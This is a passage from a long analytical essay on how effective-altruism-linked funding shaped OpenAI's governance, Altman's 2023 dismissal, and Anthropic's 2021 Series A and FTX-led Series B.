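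The $100 million figure is even less certain. Zilis attributes it to Altman, and it could have been his guess, his hope or a sum he meant to ask for. It would have been more than three times the original grant, and between half and all of what Open Philanthropy was giving away in a year. The email does not support the claim that Open Philanthropy offered OpenAI $100 million to remain a nonprofit.

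The offer, whatever its size, also probably did not stop the conversion. Zilis wrote in the same email that almost everybody at OpenAI had heard within the past day that the for-profit plan had been dropped. Musk had already ended the talks, though Karnofsky's interest perhaps made it easier for Altman to let the plan go by giving him some hope of replacing Musk's money.

The extra money never came. OpenAI did not announce a for-profit company until 2019, and in 2018 Good Ventures paid only the $10 million already due. Altman may have exaggerated the offer, or Karnofsky may have failed to persuade the donors. It is at least as likely that Karnofsky wanted a promise the founders would not make. In November Brockman wrote in his notes that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would turn out to be a lie if they started a company three months later.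 He was thinking of Musk's demands, but a condition from Karnofsky would have created the same problem.

### Whether $100 million would have been enough

A gift of $100 million would have paid for Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs more than five times over. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, it would have lasted 23 months.

But the founders had told Zilis in August that they wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset, because the data centre they needed would cost that much by itself. Brockman's upper estimate for 2018 was $150 million, and at that rate the gift would have run out in eight months. The gift was also 1% of the $10 billion they expected to need eventually. Open Philanthropy would have taken 50 to 100 years to give away $10 billion at its pace then.

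OpenAI also needed money for salaries. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing recruits. One researcher OpenAI had tried to hire in 2016 was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. Matching that for the 120 people OpenAI planned to employ by January 2019 would have cost $96 million a year. Because OpenAI was a charity, it could not pay part of that in its own shares, as a company could.

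Brockman and Sutskever also liked the idea of a company for its own sake. OpenAI's 2026 account includes their ranking of the options that November, with a benefit corporation with the right control structure first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and leaving to do something of their own third. But Sutskever said he could be happy in a nonprofit, and in January Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain one in order to keep the moral high ground, though he may have written this partly to please Musk. The founders would probably have accepted $100 million on condition that they kept the nonprofit for a few years, which could have delayed the 2019 company by a year or two. To prevent the company altogether, Karnofsky would have needed dozens of other donors as rich as Moskovitz and Tuna.

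### The capped-profit company of 2019

By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment that would return at most 50 times the money put in. The version he announced a year later raised the limit to 100 times for the first investors, so Khosla could receive at most $5 billion for his $50 million. The nonprofit would own whatever the company earned beyond its investors' and employees' limits. The higher limit suggests that investors were harder to attract than Altman had first hoped.

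The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company's first duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

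Karnofsky was on the board throughout, but his vote on the new company does not seem to be public. He did not resign over it, and Good Ventures paid its last instalment that year. In 2017 he had objected to a company that Musk would have controlled, and the safeguards may have resolved that objection.

Most of these safeguards would probably have existed without him. Brockman and Sutskever had refused Musk because they feared putting AGI under one person's control, and a charity cannot simply give investors what its donors paid for. Musk, the largest donor, did not object either. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he testified that he had not read all of the four-page term sheet Altman sent him in 2018, and that he was comfortable with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm.

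Karnofsky's influence is more plausible in the details, such as the voting rule and parts of the Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Karnofsky had joined the board to argue for this sort of commitment. But a little over two months before the Charter, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a last-minute race. The emails don't show whether Brockman believed this before Karnofsky joined the board or picked it up during Karnofsky's first ten months there.

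The voting rule was also awkward for Karnofsky. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and he later disclosed a financial interest in the company through her, which implies that she received equity. It is unclear whether OpenAI counted a spouse's equity as the director's own.

### Karnofsky's departure

Karnofsky's family ties became a much larger problem when the Amodeis left to start Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic had joined other researchers in asking OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and that they left after the attempt failed. The report relied on three unnamed people. If it is right, Karnofsky was a director when his brother-in-law asked the board to remove its chief executive. It is not known whether he supported the request, opposed it or stood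 aside, but having Open Philanthropy's chosen director on the board was not enough to get people close to him what they wanted.

Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found no announcement of Karnofsky's resignation and dated it from OpenAI's website, which stopped listing him between October and November. By then his wife had been helping to run a competitor for months. His departure had nothing to do with the terms of the grant, and he would have had to leave however he had joined the board.

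### How OpenAI chose Toner and McCauley

Karnofsky had been Toner's manager at Open Philanthropy, and in May 2017 she recommended its $1.5 million grant to the UCLA School of Law for work on AI policy, according to the biography *Helen Toner*. She later helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes her as Karnofsky's successor on the board. She had begun to distance herself from effective altruism, and said that both she and the community had changed a lot since 2014.

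The evidence that Karnofsky picked Toner is weaker. *Helen Toner*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry, says he invited her to replace him, but an encyclopedia is a poor source for a private conversation. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose her, based on their shared past and the apparent permanence of his seat. A well-connected member of the AI safety community said in 2023 that he didn't know, but guessed that Karnofsky had made the decision almost unilaterally, because nobody else at OpenAI had much reason to trust Toner without Karnofsky's endorsement.

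OpenAI had its own reasons to want Toner. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, it cited her expertise in AI policy, and Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. The board had added Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, four months earlier, so it was already looking for people who understood government. The terms that Open Philanthropy published in 2017 did not give it a right to fill the seat again. Karnofsky probably suggested Toner, and his colleagues probably accepted her both because they trusted him and because she was well qualified.

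Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure. The same member of the AI safety community thought Karnofsky had also chosen McCauley, but offered no evidence, and she did not take over his seat. Her connection to the grant is therefore much more doubtful than Toner's.

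### The vote to dismiss Altman

Three directors left in 2023, including Zilis, who stepped down as Musk prepared to launch a competitor. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, which left a board of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo removed Altman.

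Sutskever did much of the work that led to the vote, though people who trace it to the 2017 money usually point to Toner and McCauley. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg. In a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. As far as Sutskever could remember, D'Angelo probably asked him to write it. Sutskever thought dismissal was appropriate, though he said his aim was to make the directors aware of the problem. Sutskever, Murati and D'Angelo did not owe their positions to Open Philanthropy.

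The vote count in the table shows how much depended on Toner's seat. It includes Altman and Brockman as votes against, and assumes that everyone else would still have voted as they did.

| Board in November 2023 | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 4 | 2 | Altman goes |
| Toner's seat empty | 3 | 2 | Altman goes |
| An ally of Altman in Toner's seat | 3 | 3 | Altman stays |
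| Toner's and McCauley's seats both empty | 2 | 2 | Altman stays |

Toner's vote was decisive only if her seat would otherwise have gone to someone who sided with Altman. That could have happened, but D'Angelo heard the same evidence and voted to dismiss Altman, and another outsider might also have voted that way.

Altman may have seen Toner's seat in much the same way. In October 2023 she had published a paper that praised Anthropic's caution, and he wanted her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director, and at one point supported removing her. Willison (2023) quoted the writer Gwern's argument that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing allies. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three of the five votes.

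The directors' stated reasons also fit badly with the idea that effective altruists were trying to halt AI. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow down its work. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the examples she later gave, alleging that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

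Toner's conduct after the vote is easier to connect with the ideas that had brought Karnofsky to OpenAI. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, she answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Few directors with an ordinary business background would have said so, although it follows from OpenAI's Charter, which put the mission above the company. Sutskever also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. He opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

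Altman returned within days. More than 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and many of them had a financial reason to want him back. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a former employee who signed the letter says that OpenAI was in the middle of a share sale and that "people had millions of dollars on the line". The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but after 2019 they depended on employees with equity and on Microsoft's computers. If OpenAI had been a nonprofit funded by donations, its staff would have had no shares to lose.

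Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Some people in the AI safety community later argued that the grant had been a reasonable bet and that the mistake was failing to keep the seat. But the outside directors and Sutskever had enough votes in November 2023 and still lost, so one more seat would probably not have changed the outcome.

### The 2025 restructuring

The crisis also made investors nervous about a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive without warning. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after Musk, former employees and a coalition of California charities objected. That October it completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit exchanged its rights under the capped-profit arrangement for a large stake in a public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint and dismiss the corporation's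 directors.

The legal duties of the people running the business changed more than this suggests. Under the old operating agreement, the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The limits on investors' returns also disappeared. Not for Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the change, judged that the May version of the plan endangered five of the six safeguards it had identified and would eliminate the sixth, the profit caps. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* says that no court has held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

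The 2017 grant can explain very little of the resistance to the original plan. Karnofsky had left the board four years earlier, and Toner two years earlier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because OpenAI was legally a charity, and Altman and Musk had set it up that way in 2015.

If the grant affected the restructuring at all, it may have weakened the nonprofit. If Karnofsky did choose Toner, and an ally of Altman would otherwise have had her seat, then the grant helped bring about Altman's dismissal, which gave investors a reason to demand more ordinary governance. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure. The lawyers had an interest in claiming this, and it contradicted an earlier report that investors had wanted more shares than OpenAI was selling. But investors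 would probably have pressed for an end to the profit caps even without the dismissal, because OpenAI needed so much of their money. SoftBank alone agreed to invest $30 billion, a thousand times Good Ventures' grant, and could take back $10 billion of it if OpenAI did not restructure.

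## Anthropic's first investment round in 2021

Karnofsky was still a director of OpenAI in December 2020, when seven of its employees, including his wife Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, resigned to start their own company. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. In 2021, AI Business reported that at least nine OpenAI colleagues had joined the Amodeis. Several of the group had built GPT-3, the 2020 language model that OpenAI later developed into ChatGPT.

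### Why the founders left

Daniela Amodei told students at Stanford, in an interview that McDowell (2026) published, that the founders were "running towards something" when they left OpenAI. They wanted to put safety and responsibility first, which seemed easier in a new company. Fortune (2023) reported that Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. He described a group inside OpenAI who believed that language models would keep improving with more computing power, and that somebody also had to work out how to make them safe.

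People familiar with the matter told Semafor more bluntly that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Three unnamed people told the New York Times that the group had also asked OpenAI's board to remove Altman. If so, they left partly to get away from problems at OpenAI.

On any of these accounts, the founders had a reason to leave OpenAI that predated the May 2021 investment. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. So the investors did not come up with Anthropic's plan to put research first, although the founders may already have had in mind the kind of people who would fund it.

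Little is public about how the company funded itself over the next five months, but it can't have needed much at first. Paying eleven employees $500,000 each, a generous guess for a startup, would have cost $5.5 million a year, or $2.3 million over five months. A few well-paid AI researchers could have covered that from savings, or one rich friend could have paid it. The founders also didn't need money to assemble a team, since the Amodeis had managed all the other founders at OpenAI. The big expense would be computers for training models, and they could not put that off for long.

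### The $124 million

Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May. Tallinn led the round, joined by McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Schmidt and others. The company named no venture capital firm among its investors. It planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term" and deploy its systems later, but he gave no date for a product.

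Neither the valuation nor the amount each investor paid is public. Investors in a first round commonly buy between a tenth and a quarter of a company, which would put Anthropic's valuation between $500 million and $1.2 billion. A lead investor usually pays the most, so Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research may have supplied more than half of the round, but Schmidt was rich enough to have bought any part of it. McClave is also hard to classify. AI Business described him as "Infotech's James McClave", but the Jane Street trader didn't work for Infotech, so reporters at the time seem to have been unsure who he was.

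When Anthropic launched, Thoughts in Between, a technology newsletter, remarked that it was unsurprising that Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested, given the effective altruism movement's emphasis on AI safety.

Anthropic's $124 million Series A was more than OpenAI had spent in its first three years. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, it would have lasted 29 months, although training had become more expensive since then. According to Anthropic, its staff had grown to about 40 by the Series B in spring 2022.

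### Tallinn's decision

Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through MIRI, and had been an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. OpenAI named him as a donor in 2018, but Semafor reported that he had offered to support safety research there and ultimately gave no money. He may have pledged money and never paid it. If so, donors linked to effective altruism gave closer to a fifth of OpenAI's 2018 contributions than half.

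Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei approached the other first in 2021. Semafor wrote that Tallinn heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI and contacted him immediately. Forbes Kazakhstan's *How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors early that year and approached Tallinn among others. Both could be true, but if Amodei was talking to several people, the round depended less on Tallinn's initiative than Semafor's account suggests. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

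Tallinn thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make all the labs go faster. He discussed the problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time, and he was hesitant to seem to endorse the company. When he did invest, he didn't take a board seat. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who shared his worries.

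In 2023, Anthropic answered the proliferation argument by saying that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. This is a good reason for safety researchers to work with large models, but a weaker reason to found another company that builds them, unless the existing companies would not let those researchers do the work properly. Anthropic's founders believed roughly this about OpenAI.

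Answering critics online some years later, Tallinn defended his investment mostly by arguing that other investors would have taken his place. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning. He was certain that the founders could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understood it, they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He thought it plausible that sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit, but he wasn't sure.

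If he was right about the valuation, the founders gave up more of the company than they had to. This would mean that they cared enough about who their investors were to accept a lower valuation, and that Tallinn's money mainly let Anthropic ignore products for a while.

He also planned to spend his profits on AI safety. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, and he thought the world would need it most if AI advanced quickly, which is also when shares in an AI company should do well. But he couldn't easily sell the shares, and he admitted that the policy would work badly if advanced AI came very soon. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*) should make selling easier, although early shareholders usually have to wait some months. The money would probably arrive in 2027, too late to pay for the safety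 research that people wanted to do in 2022.

### The objection Tallinn accepted

Tallinn conceded that one criticism was fair. If everyone who fears AI reasons that their own investment makes no difference because someone else would have invested, each may be right, but together they may still have funded a company that would otherwise have struggled. Some decision theorists say that such a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had policies similar to his own of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, so one could ask about the combined effect of a real group.

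Dai's refusal had prompted the concession, but he didn't accept the reasoning. He doubted that one person's choice is tied closely enough to other people's for the theory to apply to humans. He had declined to invest mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans or becoming involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

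The concession weakens Tallinn's argument less than it first appears to. He expected venture capitalists to replace him, and most of them did not share his fears and would not have stayed out because he did. If they were ready to invest, they could have replaced the whole group of worried investors, not just any one member. His argument therefore depends on whether venture capitalists were ready to invest in the spring of 2021.

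By 2023 he had become much gloomier about the strategy. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, and he said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had held it back to deal with safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train them. In his 2026 interview with Hsu, he said he feared AI that could build its own infrastructure, improve itself and no longer need humans.

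Tallinn has doubts about the technology and about whether investors can restrain it, but he does not quite regret investing. He wrote that when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not seem obviously better.

### Moskovitz's stake

Moskovitz does not seem to have published his reasons for investing. A critic of Anthropic has written that Karnofsky advised him to invest. That would be unsurprising given Karnofsky's job, but his marriage would make it troubling. The claim is second-hand, though, and Moskovitz knew enough about AI companies to have decided on his own.

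Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. That is about 0.3% of the company at its September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, and nearly 17 times what the couple gave OpenAI. The transfer is little evidence of his motives in 2021, when nobody could have counted on such a return, but it weakens the suspicion that he is defending Anthropic to protect his own fortune. Anthropic did not list him among the investors in its second round.

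### The founders' distance from effective altruism

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that Dario Amodei once pledged to donate part of his income through Giving What We Can, an organisation tied to effective altruism. He now says he is not an effective altruist. In 2023 he told Hard Fork, a *New York Times* podcast, that he shared a number of the movement's ideas but objected to sorting people into tribes. His sister similarly told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology.

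By then they had good reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, because FTX's collapse had made the movement notorious and Anthropic was selling to ordinary businesses. The statements may still have been true, since plenty of people hold some of the movement's views and dislike the label. The label makes little difference to the 2021 round, because Tallinn already knew Dario Amodei, Moskovitz's chief adviser on giving was Daniela's husband, and all of them worried about the same thing. These ties probably made the round quicker and friendlier than a pitch to strangers would have been.

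The founders' later promises also fit the movement's ideals. All seven have committed to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, worth about $150 billion at the opening price when public trading began, according to InternetUA's figures. Rich people outside the movement also make such promises, though rarely such large ones.

### Twenty-one rejections

The best evidence against Tallinn's confidence comes from Anj Midha, a technology entrepreneur who helped the founders look for money. He was at the top of their call list, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he later became a partner. Most of the industry then doubted that AI models would keep improving as they grew. Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* also described him as an early personal investor in Anthropic.

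Midha introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists, and 21 said no, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), the page for a podcast interview with him. Most of them asked what GPT-3 was, according to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the interview. The founders had hoped for $500 million but came down to $100 million.

Some of this may have happened after the spring of 2021. The summary calls the deal a seed round and credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with understanding it when others didn't, but Bankman-Fried invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Midha may have combined several rounds in his account, or the confusion may come from the summary. He also benefits from a story in which he saw what 21 professionals had missed.

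Suppose the count is right and does belong to 2021. One of the 22 apparently said yes, although it isn't clear how much that investor offered. If every other venture firm had the same 1 in 22 chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one acceptance from *n* more firms would be

1 − (21/22)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The founders would have had to approach 15 more firms for a 50% chance of finding another backer, and 50 more for a 90% chance. They could have done this within a few months, though it would have been tedious. The real odds were probably worse, because venture capitalists talk to one another and a company that 21 firms have refused is harder to sell to the next one. A firm that agreed might also have offered only $10 million when Anthropic wanted $100 million.

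Tallinn's "certainly" is therefore too strong. He wrote it after ChatGPT's release, when investors were competing to fund anyone with a record in AI, and he was answering people who accused him of speeding up a dangerous technology. But Midha's story doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed without money linked to effective altruism, because a startup needs only one lead investor and the founders had little reason to keep looking once Tallinn had agreed.

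### Cohere, Adept and Inflection

Three other companies give some idea of what ordinary investors would pay for a new AI laboratory at about this time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Two of his co-authors started Adept with David Luan, who had run engineering at OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan.

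| Company | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Planned product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | None at first |
| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures | Language models for businesses |
| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global | Language models for businesses |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock, Addition | An assistant that operates office software |
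| Inflection | May 2022 | $225 million | Not announced at the time | Software that people could talk to in plain language |

The four later rounds raised $455 million in total, all within a year of Anthropic's Series A and before ChatGPT was released. So some investors were willing to put large sums into language models, and Anthropic's founders, who had just built the best-known language model in the world, had at least as strong a case for funding as anyone in the table.

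The timing is less encouraging, because Cohere's $40 million round, the closest in date to Anthropic's, was also the smallest, and Cohere already intended to sell something. Investors put three times as much into Cohere five months later. Inflection raised the most, but its round is weak evidence of what strangers would pay, because Hoffman and Suleyman were both partners at Greylock, one of the firms that invested. The companies didn't publish full terms, though Index got a seat on Cohere's board, which is normal for a lead investor.

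Three companies are also a small sample, and laboratories that failed to raise money don't announce it. The market was also changing quickly. Venture capitalists invested a record amount in 2021, when Anthropic was raising money, but few of them yet understood language models. By the spring of 2022 more of them did, but technology shares were falling.

The comparison and Midha's rejections together suggest that Anthropic would probably have raised a first round of $40 million to $65 million from ordinary investors during 2021, perhaps a few months later than it did. That would have been plenty to keep the company running. Raising the full $124 million in May without any of the linked investors looks much less likely, unless Schmidt had been willing to provide most of the money.

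### Who would have paid for research

None of the three comparison companies asked investors to fund a period of research before it thought about products. Vicarious and OpenAI had both found investors willing to do this, but in 2021 most of those investors were committed to OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had just left. Khosla owned a large stake in OpenAI, Hoffman sat on its board and Microsoft was its main commercial partner.

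Schmidt is the clearest exception. His participation is direct evidence that at least one outsider accepted a plan to concentrate on research, though Tallinn's decision to lead the round may have reassured him. Hardly anyone in 2021 would have funded a company like Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. It raised $1 billion in 2024, although it had no product and had promised not to release one for years.

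If a venture firm had led Anthropic's first round, it would probably have provided less money and expected to see customers before providing more, though it might still have allowed research. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $40 million would have lasted about nine months. If Anthropic had raised that much in September 2021, it would have needed more by June 2022, in a falling market, and the easiest way to impress new investors would have been to show them a product.

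The timing of Claude's release is therefore the most plausible thing that the linked investors' money changed. Anthropic had a version of the chatbot in 2022 but did not offer it to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT. With ordinary investors and less cash, it might have released Claude before ChatGPT came out. The Series A can explain only part of the delay, because by the summer of 2022 Anthropic had another $580 million.

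## FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic

Anthropic announced its Series B in April 2022, eleven months after the Series A. Bankman-Fried led the $580 million round, and the other investors Anthropic named were Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The list did not include Moskovitz or Schmidt, who had bought shares in the Series A. FTX's $500 million was 86% of the Series B and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

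The other investors put in the remaining $80 million. Two of them, Ellison and Singh, worked for Bankman-Fried, and McClave is the only named investor whose link to effective altruism is in doubt. FTX's $500 million was 86% of the round, so money linked to effective altruism made up at least that share and possibly all of it.

### The date and the price

FTX had bought its shares in October 2021, six months before the announcement. Its lawyers gave that date in a February 2024 court motion, Unchained and The Block reported. According to Unchained, the lawyers also said that an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay had paid the $500 million. The lawyers had FTX's records and no obvious reason to misstate the date, so accounts that put the investment in 2022 are probably based on Anthropic's announcement.

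Accounts also differ about who the buyer was. Huxiu's article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment ever", 2026) says Bankman-Fried invested through Alameda. The difference matters little here, because he controlled Alameda, FTX and Clifton Bay and moved money freely between his businesses.

FTX got about 44.5 million preferred shares for its $500 million, or 13.56% of the company, according to bankruptcy documents cited by Huxiu. That is $11.23 a share and values Anthropic at $3.7 billion. By January 2024, after Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors, FTX's stake had shrunk to 7.84%. Many reports mistakenly give this later figure, rounded to 8%, as the stake FTX bought. Dividing $500 million by 8% gives a valuation of more than $6 billion, which is much too high.

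Even $3.7 billion was a high valuation for a company with a few dozen staff and no product on sale. It was three to seven times Anthropic's probable valuation at its Series A five months earlier.

When FTX paid in October, Anthropic must still have had most of its first $124 million, so it was not short of cash. The date also means that Anthropic sold the shares when technology companies and cryptocurrencies were both close to their peak. Huxiu rightly called Anthropic lucky to be paid before the crypto slump of 2022, since a year after the payment Bankman-Fried would have had no money to give it.

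### Customers' money

Prosecutors said in a letter to the court in October 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial, that the $500 million had come from FTX customers' deposits, according to Unchained (2024). They argued that this made any gain in the Anthropic shares irrelevant, and they wanted to stop his lawyers from telling the jury about it. The jury convicted him of fraud without having to trace every purchase, and he is serving 25 years. At sentencing his lawyers still maintained that the "money has always been available".

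FTX's customers had not agreed to invest in an AI company. When they tried to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, their accounts were $8 billion short (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). Bankman-Fried chose Anthropic, so it makes sense to classify the money by his ties to effective altruism. But if he had left customers' deposits alone, he probably could not have spent $500 million on one startup, though he might have invested a smaller amount in Anthropic.

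The payment also came from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses, some months before the Future Fund opened. Fortune (2022) noted that the fund's chief executive and advisers were all prominent effective altruists, but no one has documented any role for them in buying the Anthropic shares.

Anthropic could keep FTX's money because it had given FTX shares in exchange. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can often demand the return of gifts it made while insolvent, but it is much harder for them to undo a purchase at a fair price from a seller who acted in good faith. The bankruptcy estate took over FTX's shares in Anthropic.

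### Shares without votes

Bankman-Fried led the round and put in $500 million, but he got non-voting shares and no board seat. Dario Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he believed in AI's potential and was interested in safety, but that there were enough red flags to justify these limits. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's behaviour later proved "much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had expected.

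Amodei said this after the conviction, when any founder would have reason to claim early suspicions. He may have had other reasons for selling FTX non-voting shares, such as wanting to keep control of the company. But the shares were non-voting whatever his reasons. Tallinn, who invested in the same round, has also described them that way, and added that Anthropic was well on its way by the time FTX bought them.

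It is less clear why Bankman-Fried accepted these terms. According to Grigera Naón, who drew on reporting by the *New York Times*, mutual acquaintances introduced him to Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI, and the two shared a concern about powerful AI. An investor who trusts the founders' intentions has less need for a vote. Bankman-Fried was also spending other people's money quickly, and may not have bargained hard.

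Whatever his reasons, Bankman-Fried had no formal means of changing what Anthropic did, and this is where FTX's money differed most from what a venture capital firm would have offered. Spark Capital's first investment in Anthropic, in 2023, was $75 million, less than a sixth of FTX's. Yasmin Razavi, the partner who made it, is the only investor on Anthropic's board, according to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check*. Daniela Amodei told Forbes that Razavi had "pushed us a lot to think about coding as its own vertical", meaning a separate line of business, and Anthropic's coding tool later became one of its most successful products. There is no comparable story about Bankman-Fried, though he may have had some informal influence, since founders tend to listen to someone who might invest another large sum.

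### Staff, computers and an early Claude

Anthropic planned to spend the Series B on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of compute-intensive models. Very little of it could have gone to salaries. At $500,000 a person, the roughly 40 people who worked there in April 2022 would have cost $20 million a year. Dominguez (2026), describing Anthropic's investor slides from late 2022, puts the staff at 100, which would have cost $50 million a year. FTX's money alone could have paid that staff for ten years. Co-founder Jack Clark told Big Technology that the company had tried to stay below 150 employees until the summer of 2023.

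The money was for computers. GPT-3, which Amodei had led at OpenAI, had cost tens of millions of dollars, and the founders expected each new generation of models to need much more. Amodei told investors that Anthropic could build leading models for a tenth of what others spent. Even if that was true, costs were rising so fast that a tenth would soon have exceeded the $124 million from the Series A.

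It is not publicly known how much of FTX's $500 million Anthropic had spent when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the order of events gives some idea of what depended on the money. In December 2021 Anthropic's researchers published experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The researchers must have begun this work before FTX paid or very soon afterwards, and the Series A could have covered it.

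The same is probably true of most of the research Anthropic listed when it announced the Series B. Anthropic had worked out mathematically how some very small language models operate, and had begun to explain how large ones pick up patterns. It had trained models to be "helpful and harmless", partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could do the same. It had also written about abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. The work on very small models needed few computers, and the training work needed more but still used models smaller than GPT-3.

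FTX more plausibly paid for the early version of Claude. Forbes reports that Anthropic's early money was enough to "cobble together" a first Claude but not nearly enough to train it fully to compete with ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, according to Dominguez, Anthropic had 2,500 companies on a waiting list and no revenue. An ordinary startup with that many interested customers would have faced heavy pressure to start charging them. Anthropic could wait because it had hundreds of millions of dollars from an investor who couldn't vote. FTX's money explains this freedom in the second half of 2022 better than the much smaller Series A does.

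Anthropic's caution still depended on its founders wanting to be cautious, because FTX's money could just as easily have paid for an early launch and a large advertising campaign.

### A Series B without FTX

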